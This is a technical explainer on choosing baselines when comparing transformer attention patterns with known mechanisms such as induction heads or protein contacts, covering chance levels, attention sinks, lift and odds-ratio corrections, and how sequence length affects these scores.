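# Baselines for judging agreement between model attention patterns and known mechanisms

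## What is compared when an attention pattern is checked against a known mechanism?

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, use attention to move information between positions in the input. Each attention unit, or head, produces a table of numbers showing how much each position draws on every other. Many researchers have read these tables directly to learn whether a head follows a known rule, such as linking a verb to its object or two amino acids that touch in a folded protein. They usually report an agreement score, sometimes called fidelity or alignment, which measures how well the attention matches the positions the rule picks out. This score means little without a baseline, which is the score that attention would get without following the rule.

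### How a head produces an attention pattern

Transformers work on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or, in a protein model, single amino acids. Text can be split in odd places. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) mention in *HeadVis*, a study of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, that the year 1776 enters the model as two tokens, 1 and 776. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors in a series of layers.

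Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, set out what a head does inside one layer. From each token's vector it computes three shorter ones. The query represents the token as the current element, the one for which the head is gathering information. The key represents it as a candidate for comparison with other tokens' queries, and the value holds what the token passes on. To find how strongly position i attends to position j, the head multiplies query i and key j entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d:

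score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax then turns the scores for position i into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all positions that i can attend to. The weights from one position are therefore positive and sum to 1. The head's output at i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The positions that position i can attend to depend on the type of model. A model that writes text from left to right has a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, list GPT, Claude and Llama among these left-to-right models. BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanked-out words, can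 attend to positions on both sides. In a 20-token sentence, for example, the fourth token can attend to 4 positions in GPT and all 20 in BERT.

This example uses the tokens *red fox saw red* and vectors of length 4, so √d is 2. The last token's query is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the four keys, in order, are (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0). The two copies of *red* have different keys because a token's vector also carries its position and context. The query's dot products with the keys are 2, 6, 0 and 2, and dividing them by √d gives scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 2.72, 20.09, 1 and 2.72, which total about 26.52. Dividing each by that total gives the bottom row of the table below. The rows for *fox* and *saw* use the query (0, 0, 0, 2).

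| Attention from | to *red* (1) | to *fox* (2) | to *saw* (3) | to *red* (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* (1) | 1.00 | masked | masked | masked |
| *fox* (2) | 0.73 | 0.27 | masked | masked |
| *saw* (3) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | masked |
| *red* (4) | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

This whole table is the attention pattern of one head on one input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so a single sentence produces 5,120 patterns. A researcher who searches all of them for a match has 5,120 chances to find one by luck.

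### Turning the pattern into a score

Suppose the rule is induction, in which a token that has occurred before attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The earlier *red* is at position 1 and *fox* follows it, so the target for the final *red* is position 2. The other three tokens have no earlier copy, so they have no target.

The most direct score is the average attention weight on the targets, here 0.76. Luger and colleagues use an induction score of this type. Another common score is how often the most-attended token is the right one, here one time out of one. A well-known 2019 result on BERT uses this kind of accuracy. As the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) summarises it, individual heads pick out the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns and the objects of prepositions with over 75% accuracy.

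In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) select pairs of positions by attention weight instead of starting from the targets. They keep only the pairs with a weight above 0.3 and report what share of them have the property in question. In the small table, four cells exceed 0.3 and one of them is a target, so the score is 25%.

The same pattern has now scored 0.76, 100% and 25%, and all three scores are correct. The 25% score is low because it includes the rows for tokens without a target, where most of the weight is on the first token. The other two scores leave those rows out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that real induction heads also attend to the first token when they find no earlier copy. A position that receives much of the attention regardless of content is called an attention sink, and *Measuring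 Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several reports of excessive attention to the first token. Vig and colleagues handled a similar tendency by excluding attention to the special tokens that mark the start of a protein sequence and its boundary.

### Three things that go by the name "known mechanism"

The targets have to come from somewhere, and what a high score licenses depends on where.

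The reference pattern often comes from a fact about the data, such as a linguist's parse tree or a map of contacts in a protein. Vig and colleagues counted two amino acids as in contact if they lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least 6 positions apart in the sequence. The models were trained only on sequences, yet in one of them (TapeBert), 44.7% of the best head's high-attention pairs were contacts, compared with 1.3% of all pairs. This is good evidence that the head's attention correlates with contacts, but much weaker evidence about how the head produces this pattern. Vig and colleagues suggest that amino acids in contact tend to interact, which leaves statistical dependencies in the sequences. A head that tracked only those dependencies could get the same score without representing spatial distance.

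It is just as easy to read too much into a low score, because a middle layer can encode contacts even when none of its attention heads focus on them. When Vig and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict contacts from the model's internal vectors, performance rose gradually over many layers, but the attention weights carried the information mainly in the last one or two.

Synthetic data removes the doubt about the annotation. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) generated sequences in which most tokens have one true parent, an earlier token that determines the probabilities for the current one. These probabilities vary between sequences, but the graph of parents is fixed. They proved that, when each token has at most one parent, training a simplified two-layer transformer encodes this graph in the first attention layer,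 and they observed the same result in experiments. The proof and the inspection of the model's weight matrices support a far stronger conclusion than a parse-tree match does, and an agreement score alone would not have supported it.

Other targets come from an algorithm that researchers expect the model to learn. The standard case is induction, and Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads can carry it out together. A head in the first layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, and a head in the next layer attends to keys whose predecessor matches the current token. With an algorithm, unlike a parse tree, researchers can predict attention on inputs nobody has annotated. Elhage and colleagues tested the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and found that the heads still attended to the predicted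 positions.

In this case, a high score supports only the claim that the head attends as the algorithm would on the inputs tested, not on others. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had tied to measuring line width, a task for which it attends from one newline to the previous newline. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two halves of split years and the pieces of long words. A score based on newlines would have missed both behaviours. A low score can also mislead. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from *gleam* to the line break after *dream*, which is in effect induction by rhyme. The induction score does not register this because it is based on literal repeats. Here a low score would mean only that the researchers had defined the algorithm too narrowly.

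Finally, researchers can build a known mechanism into a model. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable code into transformer weights, and *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits, with weights that look more like those of ordinary models. Because the builders know what each part does, a mismatch counts against the measuring method rather than the model, so these models are good for testing an agreement score. However, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

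### Why the score needs a baseline

Lift is the ratio of the attention a head puts on the target tokens to the attention they would get if the head attended evenly to every token it can see. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.05 on the right token. If it can see 10 tokens, an even split would give each of them 0.10, so the lift is 0.5. If it can see 1,000 tokens, an even split would give each of them 0.001, so the lift is 50. A reader therefore can't work out the lift from the weight alone.

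The number of visible tokens can be much smaller than the length of the text. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes current open-weight models that accept up to 256,000 tokens, though many of their layers attend only to a sliding window of the latest 512 or 1,024. At the 100,000th token of a document, a weight of 0.05 is about 26 times the even share in a layer with a 512-token window and 5,000 times the even share in a layer with full attention. Some of these models also replace three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that has no softmax attention pattern to check.

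Even attention is only one possible comparison. Baselines fall into four families:

- The uniform baseline is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible positions; for scores that count pairs, the background frequency (the share of all possible pairs that are targets, such as the 1.3% for protein contacts) plays the same part.
- A positional baseline is the score of a fixed rule such as "always pick the previous token", which finds the induction target in *red fox red* without any matching of tokens.
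- A null model is a deliberately randomised version of the model, its attention or the labels, which researchers score in the same way as the original; Vig and colleagues, for instance, shuffled the attention weights.
- Simpler predictors try to recover the same relation without the transformer's attention, for example from counts of how often two tokens occur together.

A head can beat one of these baselines and fail to beat another. English adjectives mostly stand right before their nouns, so in a long text, a head that always attends to the previous token will put far more than an even share of a noun's attention on its adjective, but no more than the positional baseline predicts. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for heads that track the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun. To correct for position, it subtracts each head's general attention to the preceding token before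 crediting the head.

### Agreement is not faithfulness

Beating every baseline on that list would establish that the attention matches the mechanism, but not that the match affects the model's output. An account of a model is faithful if it describes what produces the output, and testing that requires an intervention, such as switching off a head and observing what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues for this reason that attention patterns alone are insufficient evidence of causal importance. Vig and colleagues describe their own protein analyses as "purely associative".

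A head's attention pattern can match a known mechanism even if the head has little effect on the model's behavior. The head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so a weight of 0.76 on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues note that the tokens that heads attend to by default tend to have small value vectors, so they plot attention scaled by the size of the value vector. Other heads may also do the same job, in which case removing the matching head may barely change the model's behavior.

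*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads with human gaze rather than with a known mechanism. The models had to complete sequences with patterns such as AAABAAAB. In all the models tested, heads that favoured novel items followed the way people's gaze shifted from pattern to pattern. The study also switched off groups of heads and compared the damage with that from random groups of the same size. This control is necessary because removing enough heads of any kind will hurt a model. Switching off the 30% of heads that ranked highest for novelty left accuracy 14 percentage points *higher* than random removal did. Switching off the top 12.5% of heads ranked by their measured effect on the answer left accuracy 43 points lower than random removal did.

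## What score would evenly spread attention get?

The uniform baseline is the easiest to work out because it needs no second model or extra data. If a query can see n positions, even attention gives each a weight of 1/n, and every common agreement score can then be worked out by counting. The causal mask and the attention sink can both make the correct value very different from the obvious guess.

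### Chance values for the common scores

In this table, m is the number of target positions for a query, and n is the number of positions the query can attend to, including the targets.

| Score | What it measures | Value at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | Total weight on the targets | m/n |
| Top-position accuracy | How often the position with the largest weight is a target | m/n |
| Precision above a threshold | Share of the high-weight pairs that are targets | Background frequency |
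| AUROC | Probability that a random target has more weight than a random non-target | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision averaged over all possible thresholds | Background frequency |
| Entropy | How widely the weights are spread | log n |

The first row is m targets times a weight of 1/n each. If the targets fell at random among the visible positions, any head would also average m/n, however sharply it focused, because the weights sum to 1 and each target would receive 1/n on average. An average mass reliably above m/n therefore means that the head's weights and the targets are related, though the relation could be as simple as both favouring nearby tokens.

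Top-position accuracy has the same chance value, m/n, if ties are broken at random, since evenly spread attention gives every position the same weight. Software often returns the first tied position instead, so the top position would be the first token every time.

Precision above 0.3, the threshold that Vig and colleagues used, can't be computed for even attention over four or more positions, because each weight is at most 0.25. In a causal model, the only cells to pass would be the six visible ones in the first three rows of the pattern, where the even weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The useful chance value is the background frequency, which is the precision expected from a head that picks pairs without regard to the targets. Researchers have to count it over visible pairs only. In *red fox saw red*, one of the 10 visible pairs is a target, so the background frequency is 10%. Dividing by all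 16 cells of the table would give 6.25%, and this lower baseline would make the head look better than it is.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) counts a tie as half a win. Even attention makes every comparison within a query a tie, so it scores 0.5. This no longer holds if a researcher pools queries from a causal model, because even attention gives larger weights in the early rows. In *red fox saw red*, the one target has an even weight of 0.25. It ties with the three other positions in its own row and is lower than all six positions in the rows above, so the AUROC is 1.5/9, or 0.17. Counting the masked cells as zeros can distort the score in the other direction. If the only target were in the second row, even attention would score 0.90. Computing AUROC separately for each query and then averaging avoids both problems.

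The precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the threshold drops from the highest-weighted pair. If the order is unrelated to the targets, precision stays near the background frequency. For the protein contacts of Vig and colleagues, which make up 1.3% of pairs, a chance-level head would get about 0.013 on this score and 0.5 on AUROC. With very few targets, a random order scores above the background frequency on average. One target among 100 positions gives an average of about 0.052 instead of 0.01, because the few orders that put the target near the top score highly.

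Entropy, which studies often report alongside agreement scores, measures how evenly attention is spread, not whether it falls on the right tokens. It is minus the sum of each weight times its logarithm, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n weights are equal. The final *red* in the example has an entropy of 0.80 in natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.39. It would have the same entropy if the weight of 0.76 were on the wrong token. Interpreting an entropy value also requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, found heads whose entropy settled near 1 and others that settled near 10. Over 8,192 positions the maximum is 9.0 in natural logarithms and 13 in base 2, so a value near 10 could mean almost perfectly even attention in natural logarithms or considerably less even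 attention in base 2.

### What the causal mask does to the average

Because of the causal mask, the number of visible positions grows by one with each query. If every query has one target, even attention gives that target 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. The average over all n queries is

b = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n = Hₙ/n

where Hₙ is the usual symbol for the sum in brackets. For n = 100 the sum is about 5.19, so b is about 0.052. Anyone who took 1/100 as the baseline would credit an evenly spread head with five times chance. More than half of the sum comes from the first ten queries.

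Few mechanisms give every query a target. For example, an induction target exists only once a token has repeated, which tends to happen late in a text. In general, the baseline is the average of m/n over the scored queries, with m and n counted over the positions each query can attend to. If only queries 51 to 100 have a target, the baseline is about 0.014, much closer to 1/100. In a layer with a sliding window, n stops growing once the window is full.

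The same sum appears when a researcher measures how much attention one token *receives*. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), which studies attention-like matrices in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, averages the weight on a token over only those queries that can attend to it. It counts the first token as a sink if its average exceeds 0.3. For softmax attention spread evenly over 100 tokens, that average would be 0.052 for the first token, 0.014 for the fiftieth and 0.010 for the last. Early tokens therefore have a higher baseline than late ones, even though the average excludes queries that cannot attend to the token. On sequences of nine tokens or fewer, the first token would exceed the 0.3 threshold even if attention were spread evenly.

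*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) uses a count instead of an average. A token's score is the share of the queries able to see it that give it a weight above 0.2. If causal attention were spread evenly, only the first four queries would give the first token that much weight, so its score on a 100-token sequence would be 4%. This baseline is low enough for the metric to identify real sinks in sequences of ordinary length.

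### What an attention sink does

Suppose a head can attend to 101 tokens, puts 80% of its attention on the first, and spreads the rest evenly. Each of the other 100 tokens gets 0.2/100, or 0.002, while the uniform baseline is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A target among those 100 tokens therefore appears to get a fifth of the attention expected by chance, although the head has no preference for or against it. The uniform baseline can also hide real preferences. A target with a weight of 0.0099 would appear to be at chance, even though it gets about five times an even share of the attention left after the first token.

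The remedy is to remove the sink from both sides of the comparison. If the excluded positions number k and hold a total weight of a, then

corrected score = (mass on the targets) / (1 − a)

corrected baseline = m / (n − k)

For the head above, the corrected score is 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, which equals the corrected baseline of 1/100. Both steps are necessary, because dropping the first token from the count without renormalising the weights would compare 0.002 with 0.01 and barely change the error.

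*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of this. A language model judges which of two responses is better, and its attention determines how much each response token counts in training. Within a response, the first token drew 12.55% of the attention in one Llama-3 model and 8.25% in another, whereas an even share in a 250-token response would be 0.4%. Manual inspection suggested that these first tokens mattered little, so Huang and colleagues reset the first token to the average weight, 1/n, and scaled the others so that the total was again 1. For every other token, the ratio of its weight to the even share is the same as if they had removed the first token and renormalised. The example also shows that a sink-like token can occur in the middle of a prompt, at the start of a segment.

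The correction matters more in some models than in others. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured an average of only 5.46% of attention on the first token in a small standard transformer they had trained. With that experiment's context length of 512 tokens, evenly spread causal attention would put an average of 1.3% there. A 5% sink barely changes the baseline for the other tokens, but an 80% sink cuts it to about a fifth.

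The sink is also not always where a researcher expects it:

- Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that removing this token from the input of a model trained with it also removes the sink. Models trained without one form a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first, which may be an ordinary word that the mechanism could pick as a target.
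- *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes models that mix sliding-window and full-attention layers. Only the full-attention layers have a first-position sink, so one exclusion rule for the whole model would be wrong for some of its layers.
- In Transformer-XL, an older language model, Fu and colleagues observed sinks on punctuation and other special tokens.
- In the image generator SD3, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the first position with the position that actually drew the most attention. They coincided less than 0.1% of the time.
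- Some models, such as GPT-OSS, add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which works as a sink without being a token. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1 from the start. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a sink of this kind and found that it absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. Such a model may need both corrections.

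### When to exclude a position

Excluding a position is reasonable if the mechanism could never select it. A dependency parse has no entry for a beginning-of-sequence token or a separator, so attention on these tokens cannot count as right or wrong. The query's own position can also be excluded for induction or for links between two different words. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), for example, tests whether a query attends to context tokens that share its tag, and leaves the query token out of both the matching and non-matching sets. If the mechanism can select the query itself, as it can when a word is its own best match, the query's position has to be included.

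The sink is a harder case because removing it changes what the score measures, from how much of the head's attention follows the mechanism to where the attention goes when it does not go to the sink. One argument for removing it is that attention to the first token moves little information because the value vectors there are small, as Elhage and colleagues noted and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also measured. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Attention to the sink can also be part of the mechanism. An induction head that attends to the first token when there is no earlier copy is behaving correctly, but a score that excludes the first token does not count this behavior.

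Renormalising also hides how much attention was excluded. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink and 1% on the target gets a corrected score of 1.0, the same as a head that puts everything on the target. The remaining 1% may be stable or may be noise, and readers can't tell which from the corrected score alone. They need to see the excluded share, a, next to the result. It also helps if researchers choose the exclusions before looking at the agreement scores, since choosing afterwards can subtly favour the heads they hoped to find.

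### Four ways to correct a score for chance

Four common methods compare an observed score s with the baseline b. The table applies them to the final *red* in the four-token example (s = 0.76, b = 0.25) and to a weight of 0.05 on one target among 1,000 visible tokens (s = 0.05, b = 0.001).

| Correction | Formula | At chance | Maximum | Four tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | s − b | 0 | 1 − b | 0.51 | 0.049 |
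| Lift | s / b | 1 | 1/b | 3.0 | 50 |
| Rescaling | (s − b) / (1 − b) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Odds ratio | [s / (1 − s)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 1 | No limit | 9.5 | 53 |

The four-token head scores higher on the difference and the rescaled score, and the 1,000-token head scores higher on lift and the odds ratio. Both rankings are valid because the difference and the rescaled score track how much of the head's attention the mechanism accounts for, while lift and the odds ratio track how strongly the head prefers targets to other tokens. Text length also affects each of the four measures differently, so the result of comparing texts of different lengths depends on which measure the researchers chose.

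Lift has a ceiling that depends on how many context tokens match the query. In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, the query sees 5,000 context tokens, about half of which share its tag. Evenly spread attention gives each token 0.0002. A perfect head, which attends only to matching tokens, gives each of them about 0.0004, so its lift is about 2. In the 1,000-token example, a lift of 2 would mean a negligible weight of 0.002 on the target.

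Rescaling avoids this by fixing chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two human raters, and it works for any score with a maximum of 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.5. But rescaling hardly changes the score when b is small. The protein contact score from Vig and colleagues goes from 44.7% to 0.44, and a reader can't tell from the new score that the background frequency was 1.3%. The same result has a lift of 34 and an odds ratio of 61.

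For attention mass, the odds ratio equals the average weight per target divided by the average weight per non-target. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the same two averages. It divides the attention inside an object's region by the size of the region, divides the attention outside it by the size of the rest of the image, and combines the results into a score that is exactly 1/2 when attention is even across the image.

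None of the four formulas specifies how to average over several weights. Suppose one head produces both of the 0.05 weights from the earlier example, with lifts of 0.5 (10 visible tokens) and 50 (1,000 visible tokens). The mean lift is about 25, but dividing the mean weight by the mean baseline gives 0.05/0.0505, or 0.99. The same head could be reported as attending at 25 times chance or at about chance, so a reported lift means little unless the researchers state whether they averaged or divided first.

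### Who uses these corrections in 2026

Lift is the most common choice among recent studies, sometimes under another name. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, used it to find out what a model attends to while playing a character. They split the context of Qwen3-8B into the character profile, the dialogue history and the text that the model had generated itself. They then computed the lift of each part from the attention that the last token gives in the final layer. These are the lifts for well-known characters such as those from films and games:

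| Part of the context | After 6 turns | After 24 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| History | 3.57 | 1.78 |
| Self-generated text | 65.06 | 72.46 |

Jun and colleagues conclude that longer conversations shift the model away from the context it was given and toward its own output. The numbers only partly support this conclusion. The profile received less than its even share of attention throughout, but its lift rose slightly. The history's lift halved, but a growing history makes up a larger share of the tokens, so its lift can fall even if the attention it receives doesn't. The lift of 72 looks enormous mainly because the segment is tiny. Attention can't exceed 100%, so a lift of 72 is possible only for text that makes up about 1.4% of the context or less. That text is also right next to the query, and the uniform baseline doesn't account for heads that favour recent tokens.

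*EWAM* (2026) calls the same ratio "enrichment". EWAM is a robot-control model whose action tokens can attend to the instruction, the current image, predicted future video frames and one another. The researchers wanted to find the layer where attention shifts from the current image to the predicted frames. The predicted frames have 240 tokens and the image has 120, so evenly spread attention would give the predicted frames twice as much attention as the image.

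| Layer | Image: attention | Image: enrichment | Future: attention | Future: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21.48% | 1.02 | 21.15% | 0.50 |
| 13 | 13.37% | 0.63 | 24.85% | 0.59 |
| 14 | 11.09% | 0.53 | 28.96% | 0.69 |

The future frames overtake the image at layer 13 by raw attention and at layer 14 by enrichment. This handoff occurs in all 50 tasks by raw attention and in 49 by enrichment. In these averages, however, the future frames never reach their even share. In the last ten layers, 59% of the attention goes to 21 action tokens, about 16 times an even share. Task success still depended on the future frames despite their low enrichment. When the researchers blocked attention to them in layers 10 to 19, task success fell from 92.80% to 3.55%.

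Two other studies from 2026 use the same comparison with less dramatic results. *MUX* (2026) trains a model to reason in latent tokens, which are vectors rather than words, and reports that the answer tokens attend to them with a lift of 0.633, against 0.542 for an earlier method. Both values are below 1, so the latent tokens get less than an even share in either model. A sink at the first token could be responsible, since the count of preceding tokens includes that token. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which traces attention from special marker tokens, reports the attention on each type of token alongside that type's share of the input. The question takes up 14.9% of the positions and receives 27.4% of the attention in the middle layers. The tokens that describe the current state fill 38.5% of the input, so they get less than an even share even in the last layer, where they receive 32.6% of the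 attention, up from 3.0% in the first.

In *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, Le, Yin and colleagues (2026) calculate a uniform baseline and then prove that their method does not need it. They blend the weights of two models that predict product ratings, one that reasons at length first and one that answers at once, and they want to protect the attention heads that the reasoning depends on. One signal they use is the share of attention from the predicted rating to the passage where the model compares the user's tastes with the item. They call this share "decision faithfulness", although it does not come from an intervention. Evenly spread attention would give a share of about 0.036 on their music data and 0.048 on their Yelp data, because the passage is a small part of the text.

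The proof is short. Each head h gets a protection weight

exp(γ(κₕ + fₕ)) · dₕ

where fₕ is the attention share, κₕ is a score for retrieving evidence, dₕ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in that head, and γ is a constant. Subtracting the baseline η from every fₕ multiplies every protection weight by the same factor, e^(−γη). The method limits the total change to a fixed fraction of the summed weights, so the limit shrinks by that factor too, and the best blend stays exactly as it was.

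This result holds for subtracting the baseline in this formula. Dividing by the baseline would multiply every fₕ by about 28 on the music data, which would change the heads' protection weights relative to one another. Readers also still need the baseline to see that a head with a share of 0.04 is roughly at chance, regardless of how the merging method treats it.

Le and colleagues also tried dividing the attention on each part of the text by that part's length before taking shares. This changed the ranking of the heads but did not improve the predictions. The average error was 0.7544 with the correction and 0.7513 without it on Yelp, and 0.5311 with it and 0.5292 without it on the music data. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error reported for the main results, about 0.02 to 0.04, so they give no reason to prefer either version. Le and colleagues kept total attention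 because they wanted to know how much of the passage reaches the rating, and a long passage can contribute more than a short one. The length-corrected version would be right for measuring preference per token. If a mechanism averages over all earlier tokens, a head that follows it should get a lift of 1.

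## How does sequence length change the reported agreement?

A head can treat its target in exactly the same way in a short text and in a long one and still get very different agreement scores. Suppose that the target's score before softmax, usually called its logit, is 5 higher than the logits of all the other visible positions (the distractors), and that those are all equal. With n visible positions, the target's weight is

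e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

where e⁵ is about 148. The table below comes from this formula and the definitions of the corrections, not from measurements on a model.

| Measure | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Difference from uniform | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Rescaled | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Lift | 9.4 | 60 | 129 | 146 |
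| Odds ratio | 148 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| Top-position accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 10 positions, the target outweighs the nine distractors combined, so its weight is close to 1 and its lift is close to the maximum of 10. The target's weight falls to half at about 149 positions. By 10,000 positions, the distractors make up nearly all of the softmax sum, so adding more text reduces the target's weight almost in inverse proportion to sequence length, and lift levels off just below 148.

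Even with correct arithmetic, the conclusion about this head depends on the metric. A researcher who reported the raw weight would conclude that the head loses its target in long texts. One who reported lift would conclude that it gets better at finding the target as texts get longer, and one who reported the odds ratio or AUROC would see no effect of length.

### When the odds ratio stays constant

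The odds ratio is flat in this example because the number of positions cancels out:

odds ratio = (average of e^logit over the targets) / (average of e^logit over the distractors)

The odds ratio depends on what the distractors are like, not on how many there are. A text ten times as long with the same mix of distractors gives the same odds ratio. This makes it the best single number for comparing agreement across text lengths, but in real texts the mix often changes with length.

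Distractor logits are never all equal. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the target's logit is 5 above their mean. A random distractor outranks the target only 0.6% of the time, so AUROC is about 0.994 at every length, and in long texts the odds ratio settles near 20. Top-position accuracy falls from 95% with 10 positions to 54% with 100 and 0.2% with 1,000, because each added distractor could outrank the target. Longer texts may also contain a larger share of hard distractors, such as near-copies of the target, which would lower the odds ratio and AUROC too.

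The number of targets can also change with sequence length. A word that has occurred four times gives an induction head four targets. If the head favours only one of them by 5 and treats the other three like distractors, the odds ratio drops from 148 to 38, although the head still finds a correct position. In other data, such as protein contacts, targets become sparser as sequences get longer, which lowers the background frequency.

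An attention sink can reverse the trend. If an added first token has a logit 10 above the ordinary distractors and the target stays 5 above them, the target's raw weight falls only slightly, from 0.0067 with 10 positions to 0.0064 with 1,000, and reaches 0.0046 with 10,000. The odds ratio rises from 0.06 to 46 between 10 and 10,000 positions, because the sink is one of 9 distractors in the short text and one of 9,999 in the long one. Removing the sink from both the score and the baseline restores the odds ratio to 148 at every length.

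### Why attention must spread out in the end

In the first example the logits were fixed by assumption. A trained model could in principle raise its target's logit as the text grows, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that an ordinary transformer can't do this without limit.

Let M be the largest logit that a head can produce and m the smallest. The softmax numerator is at most e^M, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m, so no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n. Swapping M and m gives a minimum of e^(m−M)/n. Every weight is therefore within a constant factor of 1/n, so lift cannot exceed e^(M−m) at any length.

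The second step shows that M and m exist. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Its feed-forward parts are continuous functions, so they map closed and bounded sets to closed and bounded sets. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the vectors being averaged. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits in every layer, however long the text is, and so do their dot products. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, extended the first step to any smooth positive function that replaces the exponential, as long as it doesn't take the length as an input.

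The proof doesn't establish how soon attention starts to spread out, which depends on M − m, the gap between the highest and lowest logits. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in two Gemma models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of the 2B model and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At that length, a head with the average gap can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token. A head with the largest gap could still put over 99% on one token, and over 70% in a text of a million tokens. In the 7B model the largest gap was 32.74, which is so large that the limit doesn't matter at any length in use today. So a researcher can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular head is losing its target at a particular length.

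Veličković and colleagues also trained a small single-head model to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Dilution only partly explains the drop, because in larger sets the wrong item sometimes had the highest logit, as in the bell-curve example. Sharpening the softmax at test time, by an amount that depended on the entropy, raised accuracy on 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

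### How fast would the logits have to grow?

If all distractors have the same score, a target gets half the attention when its score exceeds theirs by log(n − 1), where n is the number of positions. This margin is 2.2 for 10 positions, 4.6 for 100, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the general rule that the margin has to grow in proportion to log n, and that any fixed margin eventually becomes too small.

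Some models therefore multiply their logits by a factor that grows with length. One widely copied method, Scalable-Softmax (SSMax), uses the factor s log n, and each head learns its own s, according to *TabICLv2* (2026). A target with an original margin of Δ then has an odds ratio of n^(sΔ). If sΔ is 1, the target keeps about half the attention at every length, while its odds ratio rises from 10 to 10,000 over the range of the first table. A fixed preference should therefore produce a flat odds ratio in a standard model but not in one with this kind of scaling, so a researcher comparing the two needs to know which model uses it.

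Theorists disagree about whether log n is the right factor. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which every token has a score of 1 with itself and a lower score, ρ, with every other token, and multiplied the scores by γ log n. When γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes even as the text grows, and when γ is above it, each token ends up attending only to itself. Attention can be selective without being trivial only at the boundary, so log n is the critical rate. They also showed that the rate drops to the square root of log n if the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, because the highest of n such draws rises further above the average as n grows and the scores therefore need less scaling.

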